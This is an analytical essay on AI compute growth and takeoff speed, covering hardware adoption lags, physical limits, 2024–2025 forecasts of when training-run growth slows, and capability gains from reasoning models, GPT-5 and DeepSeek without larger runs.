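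The model has an adjustable delay between a better chip design and its commercial release. Davidson's best guess was one year. He allowed zero for designs that existing production lines can print almost immediately, and two and a half years for designs that need a new fabrication plant. The model also distinguishes the chips made in a year from the stock of chips in use.

A reader of Davidson's post asked whether the model had another setting for the time it takes to make hundreds of thousands of the new chips and assemble them into a supercomputer. Davidson said it did not, but that a new chip would still take months or years after its release to become a significant part of the world's computing power. The reader also wondered whether rapid gains in chip design might bring longer delays than the model allowed, because the firms that make chip-making machines would have to build factories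 too. Davidson agreed, and explained that the model's one-year delay was an average over improvements that need new plants and those that don't. He also agreed that longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware.

That concession matters because chips improve so quickly in the simulations. Five years before full automation, FLOP per dollar doubles about every 2.7 years in the median case. Two years before, it doubles every 1.2 years, and one year before, about every four months. Designers might keep up with this pace if AI did most of the work. But factories need months to turn a wafer into a finished chip, so each design would be out of date almost as soon as it shipped, and designs that required new machinery would take even longer. The last year or two of simulated hardware progress is therefore probably too fast, though this may change the length of takeoff less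 than it seems. Davidson's list of the seven inputs that affected takeoff speed most included returns to software research but not the delay in adopting new hardware.

### Three feedback loops and their ceilings

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Davidson and his Forethought colleagues Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training methods and synthetic data. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots make more chips.

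To estimate the limit on software progress, they started with the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain performs while a person grows up and learns. They guessed that a model two generations after GPT-4 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, so if its calculations were as useful as the brain's, training could become at least 100,000 times more efficient. They added four to 12 more factors of ten because a brain is not the best possible learner. People spend little of their time on focused study, the data they learn from could be much better, and evolution had to work within the limits of biology. The total range is nine to 17 factors of ten, with a midpoint of 13. The midpoint deserves little weight because it depends on guesses about a future model and about how far the brain falls short of the best possible learner.

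The ceiling on chip technology is better grounded, because it depends on how much computation a chip can do per joule of energy. Present chips manage about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, and Epoch AI estimates that the present kind of chip could improve on this about 200-fold. A more distant ceiling is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, which allows at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. An operation on eight-bit numbers erases roughly ten bits, so chips could reach about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about three million times today's figure. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might exceed this limit.

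Energy also limits chip production. AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Davidson and colleagues think this could rise a hundredfold, to between 10% and 30%. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these increases would allow chip production to grow roughly 300,000-fold. Capturing all the sun's energy would add another factor of a billion.

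The table lists these ceilings alongside the lags and the growth rates that Davidson assumed for the time before AI does much of the work.

| Loop | What a gain has to wait for | Lag before it adds compute | Pace before much automation | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Experiments and new training runs on existing chips | Up to several months for a large training run | Doubles in about 2.2 years | About 10¹³× |
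| Chip technology | Production lines that can make the design, then sales of the new chip | Zero to 2.5 years to release, then years to fill the stock | Doubles in about 3 years | 200× with present chip types, about a million times or more at Landauer's limit |
| Chip production | New plants, the machines inside them, and power | Often several years | Spending doubles in about 3 years | More than 100,000× on Earth |

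None of the physical limits is close enough to make takeoff gradual. Even the nearest, the 200× improvement that remains for the present kind of chip, allows more than seven doublings. These would take over 20 years at three years each, or about two and a half years at the four-month pace of Davidson's final simulated year. Factories slow the two loops that involve chips long before physical limits would.

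The production loop is the slowest to start because it depends on new plants and power, and forecasters have since tried to estimate how long those take to build. Davidson expected AI to help here too, by raising the output of existing plants and speeding up the construction of new ones. Existing plants could produce more fairly soon, but their output would still be limited by their machines and by other parts of the supply chain, such as memory and packaging.

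### A tenfold better chip, year by year

The chip-technology loop is harder to judge because a new design can multiply the computing power that the same factories produce. Suppose AI finishes a design at the start of 2026 that is ten times as fast as the chips now on sale, uses no more power and needs no new plant. Suppose also that factories make the same number of chips every year. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 give a starting stock of 20 million H100-equivalents and yearly additions of 13.3 million. With Davidson's one-year delay, the new chip goes on sale at the start of 2027.

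The table compares three cases. In one, the new chip never arrives. In another, all production switches to it on the first day of 2027. In the third, it makes up a quarter of the chips made in 2027, three-quarters in 2028 and all of them from 2029. Brackets show growth over the previous year.

| End of year | No new chip (millions) | All output switches at once (millions) | Output switches over three years (millions) |
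|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2026 | 33 (1.7×) | 33 (1.7×) | 33 (1.7×) |
| 2027 | 47 (1.4×) | 167 (5.0×) | 77 (2.3×) |
| 2028 | 60 (1.3×) | 300 (1.8×) | 180 (2.3×) |
| 2029 | 73 (1.2×) | 433 (1.4×) | 313 (1.7×) |
| 2030 | 87 (1.2×) | 567 (1.3×) | 447 (1.4×) |

With an immediate switch, the world's computing power grows fivefold in one year, which is hardly gradual. The jump is this large because the stock at the end of 2026 equals only two and a half years of output, so one more year of output at ten times the speed adds four times the existing computing power. The jump would be smaller with an older stock. If the stock had already levelled off at 67 million, with chips lasting five years, an immediate switch would multiply computing power by 2.8 in the first year, and the full tenfold gain would take five years, until the last old chip had gone.

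An immediate switch is also unlikely. If output switches over three years, the fastest annual growth is 2.3×, less than the tripling of 2025. An enormous advance in chip design would then produce a few years of fast growth, at rates the industry has already seen. A long run of such advances would add up to far more, but each would have to go through the same factories and would replace chips that were still fairly new.

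One developer could switch to a new chip design faster than the world as a whole. In the earlier example, the largest run used 160,000 chips, and even in the slowest case factories would make that many of the new design within about three weeks of its release. The developer that bought them could do a run ten times as large almost at once, but only if it could take a much larger share of the world's computing power than before. Once that share can't rise further, the largest run grows only as fast as the world's stock of computing power, and the chip-technology loop is about as gradual as the factories' changeover to the new design.

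Developers can apply a tenfold gain in software efficiency to every chip they already own, so the 20 million H100-equivalents in place at the start of 2026 would do the work of 200 million within months, once developers had retrained their models. With the slower changeover, the better chip would not bring the stock to that level until 2029. Of the three loops, only the software loop could produce a sudden takeoff while factories kept to their usual pace.

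## 2024 and 2025: forecasts of when compute growth would slow

Between August 2024 and September 2025, five forecasts addressed when growth in the largest training runs might have to slow to the pace of the chip stock. They differ in their methods and in what they predict will run short, and their dates range from almost immediately to some time after 2030.

### What power, chips, data and distance would allow by 2030

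*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024), examined whether the world could supply a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest runs at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six more years of growth at 4× a year would lead to a run of that size.

They estimated power needs, for example, by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained on 16,000 H100s. Including its share of the servers and cooling, each chip drew up to 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts in all. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. By 2030, however, they expected chips to be four times as energy-efficient, training to use 8-bit numbers (which would double efficiency again), and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

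On the supply side, they expected American data centres to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90, with 60 of the 90 going to uses other than AI. The best-placed company might control a third of the remaining 30 and use 80% of its share for a single training run, which gives 8 gigawatts. The margin is thin, and they gave a wide range for every input.

| Limit | Largest run it would allow in 2030 (FLOP) |
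|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power from sites across the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in communication between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

For chips, they assumed that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, the pace at which advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory had been expanding. For data, they counted about 500 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text on the indexed web, over 30 times the largest known training set, and guessed that images, video and audio would roughly triple the supply. Communication is a limit because a model learns from its data in batches and has to finish one before it starts the next. Beyond a certain size, larger batches help little, so a larger run needs more batches, and each takes a minimum time because signals must travel between chips.

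Sevilla and colleagues concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power the first limit and chips the next. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about as much as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. A few months later, Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) estimated that moving data between chips could limit runs to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the earlier figure, unless developers managed to use much larger batches.

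The chip estimate now looks cautious. The median case assumes that one run could use 26% of the world's stock, or 100 million H100-equivalents, which implies a stock of about 385 million. Companies had sold 20 million by the end of 2025, so the stock would have to grow 1.8× a year to reach that level by the end of 2030. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the stock had grown 2.6× in a year. Later work also supports the power estimate. With EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI expected the largest runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), neither chips nor energy will probably stop the growth before 2030, provided that investment continues.

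The 26% is harder to defend. In the earlier example of a developer with a tenth of the world's chips, the largest run got 1% of the stock. At 1% of 385 million chips, the 2030 run would come to about 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a sixth of the trend figure. The share is uncertain even for a single machine. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 will need about two million chips, which could be anywhere from 1% to 27% of that year's production. The 2 × 10²⁹ figure is therefore what a company could reach by giving most of its chips to one run, but developers also need those chips for experiments and customers.

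### Why each tenfold step takes longer

Sevilla and colleagues said little about whether anyone would pay for such runs. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), also for Epoch AI, that cautious investors and long building times would together slow compute growth well before 2030.

Edelman and Ho began with the risk to investors. The second phase of Colossus, a computing cluster belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A cluster a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion, and nobody knows what it would earn. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expected investors to pay for perhaps ten times more compute, wait for the resulting models to reach customers, and look at the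 revenue before deciding on the next step.

The wait gets longer as the steps get bigger, because a larger order uses up ready-made capacity and requires someone to build more. The same idea appears in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which points out that anyone can rent a single chip within minutes, but that an order for about 100,000 takes months to years, and very large ones need new fabrication plants. Edelman and Ho attached costs and times to each stage:

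- Renting up to $30 million of chips takes almost no time.
- Buying $30 million to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year.
- A new data centre, at around $3 billion, takes one to two years.
- A very large data centre with its own power plant, at $10 billion to $30 billion, takes two to three years.
- A major upgrade of an existing fabrication plant, at around $30 billion, takes about two years.
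- New leading-edge plants, at around $300 billion, take four to five years.

The lead time rises from almost nothing at $30 million to between four and five years at $300 billion, or about one year for each tenfold increase. The evidence given for the longest waits is reasonable. McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity—but barriers to scale remain* reports that chip plants in East Asia reach volume production 28 to 32 months after construction starts, while delays have pushed some American plants past 50 months. Neither figure includes the planning beforehand.

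Their worked example was OpenAI, which they credited with over $15 billion of compute, growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate, its compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but they put the date at around 2035 once lead times lengthen. A simplified calculation shows where the five-year difference comes from. It starts with $15 billion of compute in mid-2025, which grows in steps of 2.2×, each ordered only when the last is finished. With constant lead times, each step takes a year. With lengthening lead times, each step takes an additional year for every tenfold increase in compute since the start. At $33 billion, for example, compute has grown by about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale (the base-10 logarithm of 2.2 is 0.34), so the next step takes 1.34 years.

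| Compute owned ($ billion) | Date on the old trend | Length of the next step (years) | Date with longer lead times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Mid-2025 | 1.0 | Mid-2025 |
| 33 | Mid-2026 | 1.3 | Mid-2026 |
| 73 | Mid-2027 | 1.7 | Late 2027 |
| 160 | Mid-2028 | 2.0 | Mid-2029 |
| 351 | Mid-2029 | 2.4 | Mid-2031 |
| 773 | Mid-2030 | 2.7 | Late 2033 |
| 1,000 | Late 2030 | | Late 2034 |

The delays have little effect at first, but they accumulate. In the step from $351 billion to $773 billion, the company's compute grows only about 1.4× a year. The result depends heavily on the added time, for which there is little evidence. Edelman and Ho allowed that it might be four months for each tenfold step, in which case the same calculation reaches a trillion dollars in early 2032.

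It also depends on the company waiting for one step before ordering the next. A long lead time does not by itself slow growth. A developer that orders its 2028 capacity in 2025 gets it on schedule, but must commit the money before it knows what its 2026 capacity will earn. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, makes the milder assumption that adding compute faster raises its cost steeply but involves no fixed wait. Edelman and Ho doubted the model's result that investing $25 trillion in AI at once would be optimal.

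So far, investors have been less cautious than Edelman and Ho expected. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. OpenAI also forecast internally that its data centre capacity would grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would increase 2.5× a year, slower than the 3× of the two previous years but faster than the 2.2× from which Edelman and Ho started. The big cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release and was still on Epoch AI's projected path in June 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Edelman and Ho's forecast may still prove right about the later steps, where lead times are longest.

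Edelman and Ho's argument was about all the compute a developer owns, not just the compute used in its largest training run. They thought a developer could keep its training runs growing 5× a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of its chips. If growth in total compute slowed, growth in the largest run would slow later, and abruptly, once that share could rise no further.

### Too few engineers

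Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt (2025), in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, looked at how far the chip industry could expand over the next decade and concluded that a shortage of skilled staff would be the bottleneck. They thought a large expansion was plausible, but found it unlikely that chip manufacturing capacity alone would let the world perform more than 10³⁶ FLOP in total by 2034.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) puts a year's production of AI chips at roughly 10²² FLOP per second. Those chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP if they ran at full capacity for a year, which is far below the bound of 10³⁶. The stock of 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would have to grow about 4.8× every year for nine years for total computation to reach 10³⁶ FLOP. If the stock tripled every year instead, the total would be around 2 × 10³⁴. The bound is therefore compatible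 with all the other forecasts here, and with much slower growth.

Davidson's median guess for the compute needed to train fully capable AI with 2020 algorithms was 10³⁶ FLOP. A developer using those algorithms would need every operation the world could perform by 2034, which counts against reaching very powerful AI by adding compute alone. But algorithms have improved since 2020, and at Davidson's pace of software progress, the requirement falls about 80-fold by 2034.

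The evidence for a shortage of staff is strongest in the United States. A McKinsey analysis cited in The Irish Times' *Chipmakers facing a crisis due to shortages of engineers and technicians* (2024) compared more than 160,000 new job openings in engineering and technical support with the roughly 1,500 engineers and 1,000 technicians who join the American chip industry each year. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has since blamed delays to the company's Arizona expansion on a lack of qualified construction and skilled workers, along with slow environmental approvals, according to All About Industries. But most leading chips come from Taiwan, and East Asia builds chip factories much faster, which suggests that the American shortage is a poor guide to the world's maximum output.

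### Money runs out before machines do

In the LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov worked from the machines that had trained each generation of models. He added up their chips, their speed in 16-bit operations and what they cost to build. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, half its 8-bit rate.

| Year | Chips in the training system | Speed (FLOP per second) | Run it allows (FLOP) | Cost to build |
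|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s (GPT-4) | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁷ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projected from the trend | 1.5 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁸ | $140 billion |

The A100, H100 and Blackwell are successive generations of Nvidia chips. From 2022 to 2026, the speed of the training system rises about 3.55× a year. Better chips account for part of this by increasing the computing a dollar buys by about 1.4× a year. The rest comes from spending, which grows about 2.35× a year.

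Nesov thought a $140 billion system in 2028 was "borderline plausible", but the spending trend leads to a $770 billion system by 2030, which he thought nobody would pay for unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop rising, compute for the largest training run would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, at 1.4× a year. It would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

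Nesov expected text to run short at about the same time, for a reason that Sevilla and colleagues had not considered. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. They need less compute than other models for the same quality but learn best from much more data. Sevilla and colleagues had assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, while Nesov expected up to 240 per active parameter. At 240, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly three and a half times as many as under the older assumption. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 2,800 trillion, which is still within the range that Sevilla and colleagues thought would be available.

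A commenter objected that 1.4× a year was too slow because it assumed that chip sellers would keep their high profit margins after demand weakened. The commenter estimated about 1.56× from the supply side, with chip area growing 1.3× a year and performance per unit of area growing 1.2×. Nesov replied that margins were at most 60% of a system's cost, so removing them would shorten the 22 years by less than three. The commenter agreed that margins could not explain the whole difference. At either rate, growth falls by more than half on a logarithmic scale, and the difference between the two matters mainly for the 2030s.

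His forecast is still untested, because the slowdown should come between 2027 and 2029. The money had not run out by 2026.

### Forty times the compute by the end of 2027

Romeo Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how much compute the leading developer would have in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. He projected that each year chips would get 1.35× faster for a given area of silicon and factories would make 1.65× as much chip area. The world's stock would therefore grow about 2.25× a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, ten times the level of March 2025. The leading company's share of that stock would rise roughly fourfold, from about 5% to between 15% and 20%, so its compute would grow 40×, or about 3.4× a year for three years.

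A little over a third of the growth that the factories supply comes from better chips, and the rest from making more of them.

The early part of the forecast has held up. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million. He expected the leading company to have about 9% of them, roughly OpenAI's share at the time. He also expected packaging and memory to limit output before wafers did, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* confirms this for 2025. He thought wafers would become the limit only after 2027, but SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* already describes a surge in demand for 3-nanometre wafers that TSMC was unprepared for.

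Dean expected chip output growth to fall from 1.65× a year to about 1.25× once wafers are the limit. If chips kept improving as before and the leader's share stopped rising, the leader's compute growth would fall towards about 1.7× a year, half the earlier pace. In the scenario, though, the leader cuts the share of its compute that goes to training runs sooner than that, from 40% in 2026 to 20% by late 2027, while the share for experiments rises from 6% to 35%. Takeoff in the scenario comes from AI researchers improving software, so slower growth in the largest training runs does not make it gradual.

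### Breakthroughs before and after the slowdown

Edelman and Ho expected compute growth to start slowing almost at once, Dean after 2027, and Nesov between 2027 and 2029. Sevilla and colleagues thought fast growth could last until 2030. A commenter on Nesov's post guessed that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, AI progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use much larger runs.

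Before compute growth slows, a developer that finds a better method can also raise its spending and its share of the chips, gaining from both at once. After the slowdown, the largest training run depends on factories and power plants that take years to build, so rivals and governments could estimate its size well in advance. A better algorithm could still surprise them, and it would run on more hardware than one found before the slowdown. By Nesov's figures, the 2028 training system would be about 14 times as fast as the 2026 one.

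## 2024 and 2025: capability gains without larger training runs

The leading models of 2024 and 2025 improved quickly on training runs that grew rather little, although the forecasts of those years mostly measured progress by the size of the largest run or by the compute developers would have available for one. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs grew about 5× a year. Developers got much of the improvement by using compute they already had for a different purpose.

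They can do this in several ways. A developer can spend less on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and more on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It can shift chips from training to inference, and let finished models think longer about each question or run in more copies. It can also take chips away from paying users and give them to its researchers. None of this has to wait for a factory, but each shift has a ceiling:

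largest possible gain = highest share the use could take ÷ share it has now

Reallocating compute matters most for uses that start with a tiny share. Suppose reinforcement learning gets 1% of a developer's training compute and could usefully take half. Reallocation alone could then increase its compute 50×. If the developer's total compute grew only 2.5× a year, the recent pace of additions to the world's chip stock, the same increase would take more than four years without reallocation. A use that already takes half of the compute can at most double through reallocation, which ordinary growth would achieve in nine months.

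### Teaching models to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model. o1 produces a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Through reinforcement learning, it learned to correct mistakes along the way and to switch approach when one was failing. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time.

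| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians | 9% | 74% |
| GPQA diamond, expert-level science questions | 51% | 77% |
| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 808 | 1,673 |
| MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 88% | 91% |

OpenAI reported that o1's AIME score rose smoothly with the logarithm of the compute used in training and in answering. Such a trend can still look like a sudden jump over time if a developer multiplies the compute by ten every few months.

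Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the gain from reasoning models as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. It fits a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores within one family of models, then uses the curve to estimate how much pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA diamond, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across several models and tests, the estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with 10× as the central value, although the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train than the models they were built on. At a growth rate of 2.5× a year, chip factories would need two and a half years to supply a 10× increase.

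The estimate is rough, since developers rarely disclose which older model a reasoning model comes from and matching the two is partly guesswork. The gain was also uneven. About a tenth of the tests that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning helped most in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and so provide a clear training signal, and little with creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken.

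Some of the gain also came from longer reasoning rather than extra training. Epoch AI could separate the two because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without long reasoning, and it found that they contributed about equally. The extra training was cheap, but long reasoning made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer, so whoever runs the model pays more for inference on every question.

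### How reinforcement learning used up its room

OpenAI's next major reasoning model, o3, came four months after o1, and OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues that this must refer to reinforcement learning alone. The earliest version of o1 on OpenAI's chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25% on AIME, which would be very unlikely if the chart counted all training compute.

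A simple projection shows how long such growth can last. It assumes that pretraining stays at one unit of compute, that reinforcement learning starts at 0.01 units and grows tenfold every four months, and that the budget for the whole run grows fourfold each year.

| Month | Reinforcement learning at 10× every four months | Budget for the whole run | Reinforcement learning the budget allows |
|---|---|---|---|
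| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 12 | 10 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 100 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

For eight months, reinforcement learning compute grows a hundredfold while the run's total compute only doubles. Reinforcement learning compute can triple over the next four months, and it grows 1.8× in the four months after that. From then on, it can grow barely faster than the budget, which depends on chips and money.

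AI companies seem to have reached or neared the ceiling about that quickly. In July 2025, ten months after o1, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart suggesting that its reinforcement learning had used as much compute as its pretraining. In his November 2025 paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached this point but were probably close.

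Ord, a researcher at Oxford, also thought the returns to reinforcement learning were poor. On OpenAI's charts, raising a model's AIME score from about 20% to 80% took 100 times as much compute for thinking, or about 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning was therefore worth about a threefold increase in thinking. That was still good value while reinforcement learning was a tiny share of the training cost. If the step from o1 to o3 took training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, OpenAI paid 9% more, once, for a gain that would otherwise have tripled the cost of every answer. When reinforcement learning already costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive.

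Ord concluded that there might be one or two more jumps before easy gains of this kind ran out. His slopes come from a few charts that OpenAI published, mostly for one mathematics test. They describe the training methods of 2024 and 2025, and a better method would change them. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how reinforcement learning scales, because the field had no reliable way to predict the gains from more of it, though it had one for pretraining.

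### Why GPT-5 was a smaller run

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, continuing that pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining.

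Epoch AI explains the reversal with round numbers. Before reasoning models, a developer might have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on everything after it. With the new methods, the developer could get the same overall performance by spending $2 million on top of only $20 million of pretraining, which cut the cost of the final run from $202 million to $22 million. OpenAI could then scale up reinforcement learning on a smaller model and still beat GPT-4.5 at useful tasks such as coding.

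OpenAI could presumably have done better by applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive on a big model, and many good problems, which people have to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023.

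GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 although its final training run used less compute, so a forecast based only on the size of OpenAI's training runs would have wrongly ranked it below GPT-4.5. Epoch AI did not expect this pattern to last, because the method had worked by raising a share of compute that was initially very small, and predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI was also adding chips during this period. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. GPT-4.5 had trained on an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, which would be 2% to 6% of the later total. Doing smaller runs while its stock of chips grew left OpenAI room to start a much larger run, once it knew how to use one, without waiting for new chips. Outsiders who tracked only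 the supply of chips would have no warning of it.

### Experiments, final runs and paying users

Even before GPT-5, final training runs used a small share of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Final runs for released models cost roughly $500 million, or 10% of the research and development spending. The rest of that spending went to experiments and other research.

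These estimates rely on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year ended, and on guesses about each run. Epoch AI's assumptions for GPT-4.5 imply a cost of between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. Still, Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that had to publish accounts before listing on the stock market. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

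OpenAI could in principle have made its final training runs up to ten times larger in 2024 by giving up all its other research. That would have been a bad decision, because developers use those experiments to learn which methods are worth a large run, and the experiments had just led to o1.

Moving chips from users to research offers less. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and inference, so closing ChatGPT and every other product would at most have doubled its research compute, and would have eliminated all its revenue. OpenAI had been shifting compute toward inference, which took only about a quarter of its compute spending in 2024. Its research budget still grew, to a projected $9 billion in 2025, because total spending rose so fast.

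### DeepSeek's few chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek had far less hardware than its American rivals. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or less than two months, and V3's test scores were comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips and performed about as well or worse.

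Most of the saving came from software. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token, while the Llama model uses all 405 billion of its parameters. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, and had chips communicate while they calculated so that the slow connections between them caused little delay.

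V3's chip-hours cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour, but that figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and test runs. If final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's research and development spending as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the full cost would be between $25 million and $58 million. DeepSeek could also learn from methods that other companies had already shown to work.

DeepSeek next trained the V3 base model by reinforcement learning alone, which took even less compute. The training gave equal weight to correct answers and the required format, and in each round the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, reports that the score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 rounds, which took about 198 hours on 512 chips. DeepSeek then used another 80 hours on the same chips, and about 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data, to produce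 R1, the released model, whose output is easier to read. The total was about 147,000 chip-hours. That is 5% of what V3 had used, and well below the 20% that Epoch AI had estimated before DeepSeek published the figures.

That jump required no new chip production, and 512 chips are a negligible part of any large developer's stock. But it was a sudden gain on one kind of test, four months after o1, so it is better evidence of how fast a known idea can spread than of how fast new ideas arrive. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company had never been short of money and that its real problem was the ban on exports of advanced chips to China. Good software made up for a lack of chips when DeepSeek caught up with the leading models, but the company evidently thought it could do more if it had the chips as well.

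### How many copies the same chips can run

In 2010, Sandberg expected a gentle start, assuming that the first human-level AI would use all the capacity of the machine running it. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, but running it takes only enough chips to hold its parameters in memory. Those chips can serve many users at once because each time they read the parameters, they produce a new token for every user in the batch.

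Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how far this sharing goes. The estimate is for Kimi K2.6, an open model that scored about as well in spring 2026 as GPT-5 had the previous August, running on the 3.4 million Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold in two server models by the end of 2025. In theory, adding users to a 72-chip rack raises its total output until there are about 870 users, when calculation replaces memory as the limit. Correcting the theory against 111 real test runs lowered the estimate for a rack of the older server model to about 400,000 tokens a second for short requests.

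The result depends on how much text the model has in its context. Epoch AI assumes that users want at least 35 tokens a second, so dividing the total output by 35 gives the number of streams, or copies of the model running at once.

| Text in view per request (tokens) | Output of all these chips (tokens per second) | Streams at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
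| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

These chips are about 40% of the world's AI compute, or roughly 8 million H100-equivalents. The largest training run in the earlier example used 160,000, or 2% of that. When the run ends, its chips could support between 290,000 and 11 million streams of a model like Kimi K2.6.

These figures strongly suggest that a compute-limited AI would have spare hardware to run on. One copy would fill the 160,000 chips only if it used about 290,000 times as much compute as a long-context stream does now.

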